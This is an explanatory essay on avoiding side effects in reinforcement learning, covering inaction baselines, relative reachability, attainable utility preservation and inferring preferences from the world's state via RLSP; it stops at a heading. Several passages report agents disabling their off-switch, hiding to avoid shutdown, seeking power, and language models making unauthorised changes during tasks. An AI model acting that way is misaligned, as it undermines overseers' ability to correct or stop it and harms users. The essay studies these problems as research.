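# Inferring human preferences from the state of the world instead of measuring impact against inaction

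## Side effects, impact penalties and the inaction baseline

In reinforcement learning, a side effect is a change an agent causes that its task does not require. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room. One family of remedies subtracts an impact penalty from the agent's reward that grows with how much the agent changes the world. Most proposals measure this change against an inaction baseline, which is the state the world would have been in if the agent had done nothing.

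Such a penalty gives an agent little reason to meddle, but also no reason to stop a disaster that would happen if it did nothing. In 2019 a group based mainly at UC Berkeley proposed inferring what people want from the state in which they have left their surroundings. In 2020 a group at DeepMind proposed rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Both proposals use the same few terms, which can be explained with the single example of a household robot.

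### The vocabulary

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. A fragile vase stands in the middle of the room.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole and whether the door is open. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as stepping left or doing nothing (a "noop"). A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For instance, stepping onto the vase's square leads to a state with a broken vase. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. Here it is 1 for arriving at the purple door and 0 for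 everything else. States, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process, the field's standard mathematical model. Reinforcement learning means searching for a policy that collects a high total reward in such a process.

The total usually gives less weight to later rewards. A reward that arrives after *k* steps is multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the reward of 1 at the door is worth 0.81 from four steps away and 0.74 from six. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so γ = 0.95 means the task has a 5% chance of ending at each step. A state's value is the expected discounted total from that state onward.

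The planning horizon is the number of steps over which an agent adds up rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave their simulated planning agents a horizon of nine steps. Such an agent ignores a vase that topples on the tenth step.

### What a reward function omits

Suppose the straight path to the purple door takes four steps and crosses the vase's square, while the detour takes six. The straight path is worth 0.81 and the detour 0.74, so the best policy breaks the vase. This policy correctly follows Alice's instruction, but she specified only the door and left out the vase, so a small difference in value was enough to determine the path.

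Alice could add a negative reward for broken vases. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) object in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every such disruption in advance. A reward function that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the others zero weight, so an agent that maximises it will disrupt any of them for the slightest advantage in its task. Designers can patch the reward after each accident, but the patches do not cover accidents that nobody has yet seen or imagined.

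This difficulty resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A formal description of an action has to cover what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and the list of unchanged things has no obvious end. Shah and colleagues apply this to rewards and explain why people forget to say what should stay unchanged. Alice's preference for an intact vase is already satisfied when she gives her instruction, so it does not occur to her to mention it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) accordingly split the reward a designer has in mind into a task part and an environment part. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right because they were thinking about the task, and most of their omissions are in the environment part.

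Language models, like simulated robots, can cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the model also made a change that the user had not authorised, such as commenting on a linked internal ticket after answering a customer's email about an outage. Most of these cases came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. The share was 4.1% for unambiguous tasks.

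### The general form of an impact penalty

One could simply forbid irreversible changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reject this with the example of an omelette. Nobody can make one without breaking eggs, so an agent under a strict ban would refuse the task however high the reward. They therefore subtract a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. At each time step *t* the agent receives

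$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the reference state, or baseline, for the same moment. The function *d* measures how far $s_{t+1}$ deviates from $s'_{t+1}$, and the weight β sets how much deviation matters relative to the task. In Alice's room, the detour is the better choice if the total penalty for the broken vase is above 0.08. In the kitchen, the robot still breaks eggs as long as the penalty for breaking them is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

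Papers across the field use the same structure with different notation. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote it as *U* = *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the AI's goal and *R* is its impact. They put an upper bound on *u* but none on *R*, so that a very capable system could not offset a huge impact with a huge gain on its task. The penalty's weight is still hard to set. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage, without finding a useful value in between.

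The choice of measure *d* is separate from the choice of baseline. Two measures recur in this literature. Relative reachability, from Krakovna's group, penalises the agent only for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline state. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner's group, penalises both gains and losses in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Neither measure depends on whether anyone welcomes the change.

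### Three reference states

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$, which here is the room as it was when Alice switched the robot on. It works where the robot is the only source of change. But the hands of a clock move, as Turner and colleagues observe, and other people act too, so the world drifts away from $s_0$ whatever the robot does. A robot penalized for this drift has an incentive to stop the clock and obstruct the people. Krakovna and colleagues call such behaviour interference, meaning a departure from the default course of events for a reason other than the task.

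The initial inaction baseline avoids penalizing the robot for such changes. Its reference is the state the world would be in at time *t*, written $s_t^{(0)}$, if the robot had done nothing since the start of the episode. The clock's hands move the same way in that imagined world as in the real one, so the robot isn't penalized for their movement. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar baseline, the world in which the AI was never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the switch-on signal has to cross an unstable gas and has a tiny chance of failing.

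The inaction baseline also causes a problem when the task is to change what would have happened. Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards its destruction, and a robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot receives a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. Its best plan may be to lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own earlier action to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

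Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent it. This baseline is the state $s_t^{(t-1)}$ that would result if the robot behaved as it really did up to the previous step and then took a noop instead of its latest action. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase, and after that the baseline includes the safe vase. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase still falling from a high window, designers add inaction rollouts, which simulate inaction forward from both states so that the outcomes can be compared.

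Rollouts do not prevent every side effect. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that must open the front door to go to the store. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so shutting the door does not reduce the robot's penalty.

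Choosing among these baselines partly means guessing how people have arranged the world. According to Turner and colleagues, the starting-state baseline assumes that the present arrangement is good, and the initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will lead to good outcomes. Stepwise inaction assumes that these processes, including other people's behaviour, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

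"Doing nothing" also needs a definition, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really passive. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where a noop (taking no action) would probably cause a crash. Researchers in this field therefore use the term "baseline policy" for the default course of action that generates the baseline state. The designer has to specify this policy, which is usually to do nothing.

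### The burst pipe

Now suppose a pipe bursts in Alice's kitchen while the robot is on its way to the purple door. The robot can reach a valve. Alice is out, and her instruction was only about the door.

If the robot had done nothing since the morning, the kitchen would have flooded. The initial inaction baseline therefore includes the flood, and a robot that walks past the running water incurs no penalty. Closing the valve would delay it by a step or two on the way to the door without reducing the penalty, which is already zero and cannot go lower. AUP may even penalize closing the valve, since a dry kitchen can change how well the robot could pursue its auxiliary goals. The stepwise baseline with rollouts also treats the flood as the default, because the kitchen floods if the robot does nothing when it could close the valve. The robot would have a reason to act only if the water blocked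 its own path.

This follows from the purpose of the baseline, which is to filter out outcomes that the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues concede that a default course of action can end badly, but they reply that the bad outcome is then not the agent's side effect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise says that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance. The complaint is that, although nobody in this debate claims the flood is acceptable, it would not lower any term in the objective of an agent that maximises task reward minus impact.

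If Alice added a reward for preventing floods, she would also need one for fires, gas leaks and open freezers, and would end up writing the endless list that the penalty was supposed to spare her. Returning to the starting-state baseline would help with the pipe, because the kitchen was dry at the start, but it would also bring back the incentive to obstruct anyone who changes anything.

### Four test cases and three positions

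The proposals differ in how they handle four small cases. A vase stands on the robot's shortest path and will stay whole unless the robot breaks it. In a simulation from Krakovna's group, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it unless the robot knocks it off the belt. A pipe will flood the kitchen unless the robot closes the valve, and nobody in the house wants the flood. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a toy train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. The battery supply is never replenished, so keeping the train running permanently uses up a battery.

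Researchers take three competing positions on such cases. Armstrong and Levinstein, among others, keep an inaction baseline and rely on exceptions that designers add for the large effects they want. Shah and colleagues favour state inference, which estimates people's preferences from the state of an environment where they have already acted, using an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues propose a future-task reward, which gives the agent extra reward for how well it could complete tasks it might later receive in the same environment.

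## The case for keeping an inaction baseline

The robot that walks past the burst pipe complies with an inaction baseline. Defenders of the baseline think this is the right result for a side-effect penalty, and that designers who want the robot to prevent floods should say so elsewhere in its instructions.

### What the baseline is for

Adam Shimi raised the complaint about bad defaults in a LessWrong comment on Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a post by Victoria Krakovna. He suggested that an impact measure should assign a value to the baseline itself. The agent should be penalized for changing a good default, but it should depart from a terrible one, as when a car will run down a pedestrian unless it brakes.

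Krakovna replied that the baseline only filters out what the agent did not cause and does not specify what should happen. Specifying that usually requires human input for each new environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Shimi answered that killing someone by doing nothing still feels different from an inaction that harms nobody. Krakovna agreed that impact measures do not distinguish between the two. She argued that if designers never deploy an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She suspected that some of Shimi's intuition came from the word "killing", which implies responsibility.

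Her argument treats an idle agent as equivalent to an absent one. This is harder to accept when the robot is standing next to the valve, since most people would blame a human who stood there and watched the water rise. Her argument also does not settle whether an agent's objective should contain anything besides its task and its side effects.

Shimi also proposed comparing every outcome with the present state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, liked the idea but saw a serious flaw. An agent that is running now and could avoid being switched off would receive a heavy penalty for letting anyone switch it off.

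In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues test the filter in the sushi restaurant. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish from the belt. With the starting state as baseline, agents under a relative reachability or attainable-utility penalty removed the dish and scored 0, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. With either inaction baseline, agents under the same penalties scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to either remove the dish or avoid it. These scores are averages over 20 runs in a very small world, and the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

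The same filter now appears in work on pricing the risks that software agents create. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects if it changes the probabilities for a designated external item, such as a ledger or a database, compared with a no-op, and the agent cannot reverse the change alone within set limits of time and cost. Issuing a refund or sending an email qualifies, but letting somebody else's mistaken payment go through does not, because the payment would also go through under the no-op.

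### The open door

Anyone who keeps an inaction baseline still has to choose whether to imagine that the agent did nothing from the start of the episode or that it only skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue for the first, using the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go to the store.

Once outside, the robot can walk on and let the wind break the vase, or it can first close the door. Suppose a broken vase adds one penalty point, and the positions of the door and the robot add none.

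Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the robot gets a one-point penalty when it opens the door and no further penalty for walking on. Closing the door does not remove the penalty. A measure that also counts gains would add a second point for closing it, because the vase now survives when it would have broken under the default.

The initial baseline compares each state with how the house would be if the robot had never moved, in which case the vase would be intact. The robot gets no penalty for opening the door or arriving at the store as long as the vase is intact, but it loses a point if it arrives with the vase broken.

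| | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Initial baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves the door open | 1 | 1 |
| Robot closes the door | 1, or 2 if gains also count | 0 |

Closing the door takes an extra step, which reduces the robot's discounted return by a little under 0.05 when γ = 0.95 and the reward is 1. Under the stepwise baseline, closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so the robot leaves it open. Under the initial baseline, the robot closes the door whenever the weighted penalty for the vase exceeds that loss.

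In a more alarming version from Krakovna's post, a car accelerates towards its destination, after which doing nothing would carry it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The stepwise penalty for the collision applies when the car accelerates, whether or not it later stops. Stuart Armstrong commented that this makes the stepwise penalty inconsistent over time. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a related case, in which a car on a winding road would crash at any moment if the agent did nothing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the baseline is a crash.

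The initial baseline also has a drawback, because it brings back the incentive to offset. Krakovna would prevent this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that these continuing rewards give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that people want a robot to shut the door behind it, but that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. They suggest counting inaction over a limited window.

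Not all researchers follow Krakovna's recommendation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for its agent, on the grounds that this baseline penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction.

### Measuring change without measuring value

Whichever baseline the designer picks, the penalty also needs a way to measure distance from it. The two main measures use no information about what people like, which is the second attraction of this position.

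Relative reachability starts from a number for how easily the agent can get from a state *x* to a state *y*:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from *x* to *y*, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for distance. *R* is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with the baseline state $s'_t$ and averages the loss of reachability over all *n* states *y*:

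$$\text{RR penalty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t;y) - R(s_t;y)\big)$$

The maximum with zero throws away every gain, so only losses count.

If a robot can stand in ten places in a room with two vases, each whole or broken, there are 40 possible states. With $\gamma_r$ set to 1, only permanent losses matter. While both vases are whole, the robot can reach all 40 states. Once it breaks one, it can reach only 20, and the relative reachability penalty is 20/40, or 0.5. Breaking the second leaves 10 and raises the penalty to 0.75. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. Its penalty is 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other. The 2018 experiments support this in a world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Under the older measure, the agent jammed the box into a corner permanently,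 while under relative reachability it took a slightly longer path and kept the box movable.

AUP measures impact using goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues give the agent auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ alongside its task reward *R*. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the highest discounted total of $R_i$ the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the no-op.

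$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, which makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes them to 8 and 3. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3 and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner's experiments, the action subtracts about 0.2 from the agent's reward. A rule that counted only losses would subtract a third as much.

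It seems odd to charge an agent for becoming more capable. Turner's reason is shutdown. If the agent expects that people will switch it off unless it acts, then hiding somewhere in the factory raises its auxiliary values compared with the default, and a penalty on losses alone would let it hide for free. In the 2018 experiments with the initial inaction baseline, agents that paid only for losses disabled their off-switch, and agents that paid for changes in both directions left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note the drawback, which is that charging for gains can also hold the agent back from changes people want, a rescue among them. (Relative reachability has a close relative in the future-task reward, which creates the same incentives in a deterministic world once it includes a baseline policy.)

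People choose the weight λ, and a bad choice can stop the agent from working. In Turner's simulations, reaching the goal ended the episode and the pursuit of every auxiliary goal, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps AUP's comparison with a baseline action but adjusts λ while the agent runs. It uses a statistical method that limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, though people still have to define which outcomes are undesirable.

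These measures need surprisingly little information about what people want. Turner's group drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect. They attribute this to a correlation between the abilities to achieve different goals. Broken factory equipment, for example, interferes with most goals anyone might have in the factory, including the one the designers meant to specify. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals therefore tends to preserve its ability to achieve the intended one, even without knowing which it is.

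A penalty measured against inaction, such as AUP's, might still work when value learning fails. Suppose a robot has wrongly concluded that Alice dislikes her vases. A safeguard built on that conclusion would let the robot smash them. AUP's penalty has no term for Alice's taste in vases, so the error does not affect it. An agent that knew human preferences perfectly would not need the penalty. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced AUP, compares the penalty to techniques that keep a statistical model from overfitting its training data.

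Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that which features of the world matter is a complicated question about human values, whereas "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. Nobody has yet stated that core precisely. Armstrong and Levinstein's approach does not need a precise statement. It describes the world through millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values for these variables. The AI only has to estimate the variables, and the hope is that it could not take over the world without disturbing some of them.

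Naiff and Goel doubt that one can leave human concerns out of an impact measure altogether. They imagine an AI that notices its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. Killing everyone alive would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. The measure therefore has to include some idea of which features matter to people, even if it doesn't rank them.

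It also requires knowledge of the world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing impact measures need to observe the state of the environment, which is difficult for advanced agents in open-ended surroundings.

### Deflecting an asteroid with low-impact agents

The third defence is that people who want a disaster prevented can ask for it. Armstrong and Levinstein consider a case where asking seems useless, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and a correctly aimed laser would deflect it. The AI's goal *u* can be to save the planet, but doing so would also have an enormous impact *R*, because without the AI the asteroid would hit. Since *u* has an upper limit and *R* has none, the AI would refuse. Lowering the penalty weight may not help, since news that an AI had acted could itself affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

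Designers cannot list all the harms they fear, but they usually know what benefit they want, so the proposed solution is to exempt that benefit from the penalty. In the simplest version, the AI sends a message and the penalty excludes the message's contents. This blocks every other route of influence but leaves the message as dangerous as before.

The asteroid example uses two AIs, called Alice (not the owner of the vase) and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate for the laser and Bob the vertical one. The designers give Alice an objective that counts only worlds in which Bob was never turned on, however unlikely those are. In such worlds the laser lacks a vertical coordinate and misses, so Alice can give the correct number and still have almost no impact. Bob's objective likewise counts only worlds without Alice. Since both are actually running, the laser receives both coordinates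 and deflects the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape or to hide something dangerous in her number, that would count as an impact even in worlds without Bob, so the penalty would deter her.

The scheme fails if the two AIs can observe each other. Two robots in the same room would each have to act as though the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein call the resulting behaviour undefined. They considered having each AI learn a general concept of low impact in worlds without the other and then apply it everywhere. But "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also counts as low impact in those worlds, and they found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

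The same structure can arise by accident. Arbital describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each finds that the other would have finished the task anyway, so it scores its own impact against inaction as close to zero, even though together they may change a great deal. Armstrong was the first to notice this problem too.

Alice the householder needs none of this machinery to deal with a burst pipe, because she can reward a dry kitchen. The weakness of the third defence is that she would have to think of countless other disasters beforehand. Arbital gives the example of an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant. The operators would want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, even if they hadn't mentioned one. But deciding which consequences people welcome is a question about values, and low impact was attractive because it seemed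 to avoid such questions.

### How much the agent must know about people

Researchers who favour impact measures disagree about how far these measures can avoid relying on human preferences. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Armstrong wrote that the red-light case shows a need for more "semantic structure", meaning information about what things are and why they matter. This information would distinguish killing a pedestrian, which is a disaster, from startling a pigeon off the road. Krakovna replied that the distance measure already separates the two, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon.

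Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, found this hard to believe. He imagined an AI that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have particular views about how these lives compare, and he doubted that anyone could reproduce those views by adjusting constants in a formula for lost options.

Turner answered by separating two purposes of an impact measure. One is to stop a highly capable AI from catastrophically seizing power, and the other is to discourage unwanted side effects such as broken vases or the wrong choice between cats and pigeons. He cared mainly about catastrophe, since he thought the everyday side effects of a superhuman agent were a lost cause unless somebody first solved the problem of power. He expected a clean solution to that problem, if one exists, to need no semantic structure. He thought researchers could also get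 a long way on side effects without semantic structure, but that a full solution would need it. Some side effects depend on human values, as with the cats and pigeons. Others are too far away to affect the agent's own options, so a vase on the other side of the planet will never affect AUP's calculations.

The second reason limits the whole family of measures. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own future options. Alice's kitchen affects the penalty only to the extent that the robot could use it.

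Holtman accepted that preventing catastrophe should take less semantic structure, but he thought Turner's approach left out the other parties. He thought seeking power becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seekers with different goals share an environment, so a theory of it needs at least two players. Turner thought it should be enough for the AI not to gain much power for itself. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes an approach closer to Holtman's, measuring people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals and having the AI increase the total. Such an AI could have a reason to close Alice's valve, but it would no longer be a low-impact agent.

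Krakovna then clarified that she wanted impact measures to use as little semantic structure as possible, but agreed that they would probably need some. She suggested that an agent might learn part of this structure without explicit human input by observing how people have arranged the world, as RLSP does. The designer could then use what the agent learned to give some states or goals more weight in the penalty.

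## Inferring what people want from the state they leave behind

Krakovna would use what an agent learns from people's surroundings to improve an impact penalty. Shah and colleagues use no penalty. Their robot estimates Alice's reward function from the state of her house when she switches the robot on, then acts on both that estimate and the task she has given it. They also explain why inaction looks so safe.

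### Why doing nothing looks safe

Before the robot arrived, Alice had lived in her house for some time, putting the vase where she wanted it and keeping the floor clean. Most changes to the house would make it worse to her, so a robot that does nothing will rarely upset her. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the appeal of inaction this way. If this is right, inaction is safe because of the work Alice did earlier, and it would have no such advantage in a house that nobody had arranged.

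A robot that measures its impact against inaction benefits from Alice's work but learns nothing about what the work was for. Penalizing change also discourages the robot from doing chores, which are changes to the house that Alice wants. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee might go out and buy a cup, because making coffee would affect the water and the coffee maker.

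They also describe a robot waiter that earns a reward of 1 for each dish it serves and discounts later rewards, so it hurries. It might track oil across the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine bottles. If the power failed, it would keep serving, although the diners would want it to get out of the way or help. A rule to minimise impact might prevent all of this, but it would not stop the robot from dividing each dish into several smaller ones to collect more rewards, because that fault lies in the task reward.

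State inference means working out what Alice's earlier efforts were for. If Alice wanted the floor dirty, she would have dirtied it, and if she didn't care, she would at some point have walked across it in dirty shoes. The floor is clean, so the remaining explanation is that she wants it clean. A vase on a table is similar, because it is easy to knock over. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah calls the vase's position an unstable equilibrium and takes the fact that it is still standing as a sign that people care about it.

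A feature of the house that took effort to produce or maintain is improbable under most reward functions, so it is evidence for the few that would have made the effort worthwhile. Dust on the vase is not evidence that Alice wants it there, since dust settles whatever she wants. The same reasoning can reveal tasks as well as prohibitions. A basket of apples near an apple tree is evidence that Alice wants apples picked, because someone had to pick them.

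This evidence also takes little extra human effort to collect. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah notes that existing methods need a lot of expensive human feedback to learn even simple tasks. Alice, however, arranged her house for her own reasons, and she does no extra work when a robot looks at it.

### A model of Alice

The most direct way to infer Alice's preferences would be to simulate what she would have done under every possible reward function, then keep the functions that result in the house's current state. No computer could finish this, because there are infinitely many reward functions. The Berkeley group's algorithm, RLSP, makes the search manageable with two assumptions about Alice.

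First, her reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a state:

$$r(s;\theta) = \theta^{T} f(s) = \sum_i \theta_i f_i(s)$$

In the room with the purple door, the features *f* count the broken vases and record whether Alice is standing on a carpet or at one of the doors. Each weight in θ is a number for how much she likes or dislikes one feature, so learning her reward means finding these weights.

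The other assumption is that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she usually picks the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when more is at stake. The probability that she takes action *a* in state *s* at time *t* is

$$\pi_t(a \mid s,\theta) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a;\theta) - V_t(s;\theta)\big)$$

Here *Q* is the reward she can expect after taking the action, and *V* is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*Q*) over all her actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two actions differ in *Q* by 0.1, she picks the better one about 52% of the time, compared with about 95% if they differ by 3.

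To find *Q*, the algorithm works backwards from the last step:

$$Q_t(s,a;\theta) = r(s;\theta) + \sum_{s'} V_{t+1}(s';\theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here *s'* is a possible next state and $\mathcal{T}$ is the transition function, so the robot must know how the world works before it can predict what Alice would do.

This model of a person comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Brian Ziebart and colleagues published this version in 2010 under the name maximum causal entropy. It normally requires recordings of the whole behaviour, but RLSP has to work from the final state alone.

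### Summing over possible pasts

Call the state that the robot observes $s_0$, and suppose Alice had been acting for *T* steps before it, starting from $s_{-T}$. A past τ is one complete sequence of states and actions that ends in $s_0$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$p(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$$

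The robot did not see which past took place, so it adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

RLSP searches for the weights θ that make this sum large, which represent the preferences that make the observed state of the house most probable.

A constructed example, whose numbers do not come from the paper, shows how much a single vase can reveal. Alice crosses the room once. The direct route goes through the vase and breaks it. Leaving the vase aside, this route is better for her by 1 than the detour, because it is shorter. If she is indifferent to breakage, the probability that she takes the detour and the vase survives is

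$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1}} \approx 0.27$$

If breakage costs her 3, the direct route becomes worse than the detour by 2, and the probability of survival is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

The robot finds the vase intact. If it started with even odds between the two hypotheses, the probability that Alice cares about the vase is now 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. If the vase were still intact after five such trips, that probability would be above 99%, because the vase would survive all five with a probability of 0.53 if she cared and 0.0014 if she were indifferent. The evidence against her wanting the vase broken is even stronger. If breaking it were worth 3 to her, the vase would survive a single trip only 2% of the time.

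The evidence is strong because Alice had a reason to go through the vase. If the detour had been better for her by 1, the intact vase would raise the probability that she cares about it to only 57%. In one of the paper's tests, RLSP broke a vase that stood far from any path Alice would have taken.

### Following the gradient

With two hypotheses, the robot can simply compare them. With a continuous range of weights, RLSP uses gradient ascent, which means that it repeatedly changes θ in the direction that most increases the logarithm of $p(s_0 \mid \theta)$. The derivative of any probability *p* equals *p* times the derivative of its logarithm, so

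$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{p(s_0 \mid \theta)} \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0,\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average over possible pasts. Each past contributes the gradient that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would compute from a recording of that past. Each past's weight is the probability that it happened, given the observed state and the current guess about Alice's preferences.

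The gradient for a single past is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( f(s_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s'_{t+1})\big] - \mathcal{F}_t(s_t) \Big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is the total of each feature that the model expects from state *s* onwards. In a world without chance, this reduces to the features that occurred in the past minus the features that the current θ predicted from the same starting point. If less of something occurred than the model predicted, its weight goes down.

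When outcomes are random, Alice does not know which state will follow her action. The expectation in the middle accounts for this, so RLSP does not attribute chance outcomes to her preferences. Ziebart's group used an approximation that becomes accurate with many recorded demonstrations, but Shah and colleagues had only one state to learn from, so they derived the exact gradient.

In the constructed example, suppose RLSP starts with a weight of 0 on broken vases. The model then predicts 0.73 broken vases for one trip, and the robot sees none. The gradient is 0 − 0.73, which pushes the weight below zero. At a weight of −3 the model still predicts 0.12 broken vases, so on this evidence alone the weight would keep falling forever. A Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that makes extreme weights improbable before any observation, prevents this.

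With a prior centred on zero and a variance of 1, the inferred weight is about −0.60 after one trip and −1.68 after five. A robot for which the direct route is also better by 1 would still break the vase given evidence from one trip, but go around it given evidence from five.

Averaging over pasts also explains a small error in the results. Suppose half of the detours cross a carpet and Alice has no opinion about carpets. Before the state of the room is taken into account, the model gives her a probability of about 0.13 of crossing the carpet. Only detours leave the vase whole, so an intact vase raises that probability to 0.5. This difference wrongly increases the carpet's weight. The difference shrinks to about 0.06 once broken vases have a weight of −3, because the model then predicts that most trips are detours even without the evidence from the room.

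RLSP uses dynamic programming because listing the pasts one by one would take too long. With five possible actions per step, there are nearly ten million action sequences of ten steps. The algorithm moves forward through time and stores, for each state, the probability that Alice is there and the gradient accumulated on the way. Many pasts pass through the same state, so it can handle them together. It still has to list every state, which is possible only in a very small world.

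The researchers also wrote a version that samples from the full range of plausible weights instead of picking the best ones. It was slower and noisier in early experiments, so they did not test it further. They thought it could help in future work, since a robot that tracked which weights were uncertain could act cautiously or ask Alice about them.

### Adding the task back in

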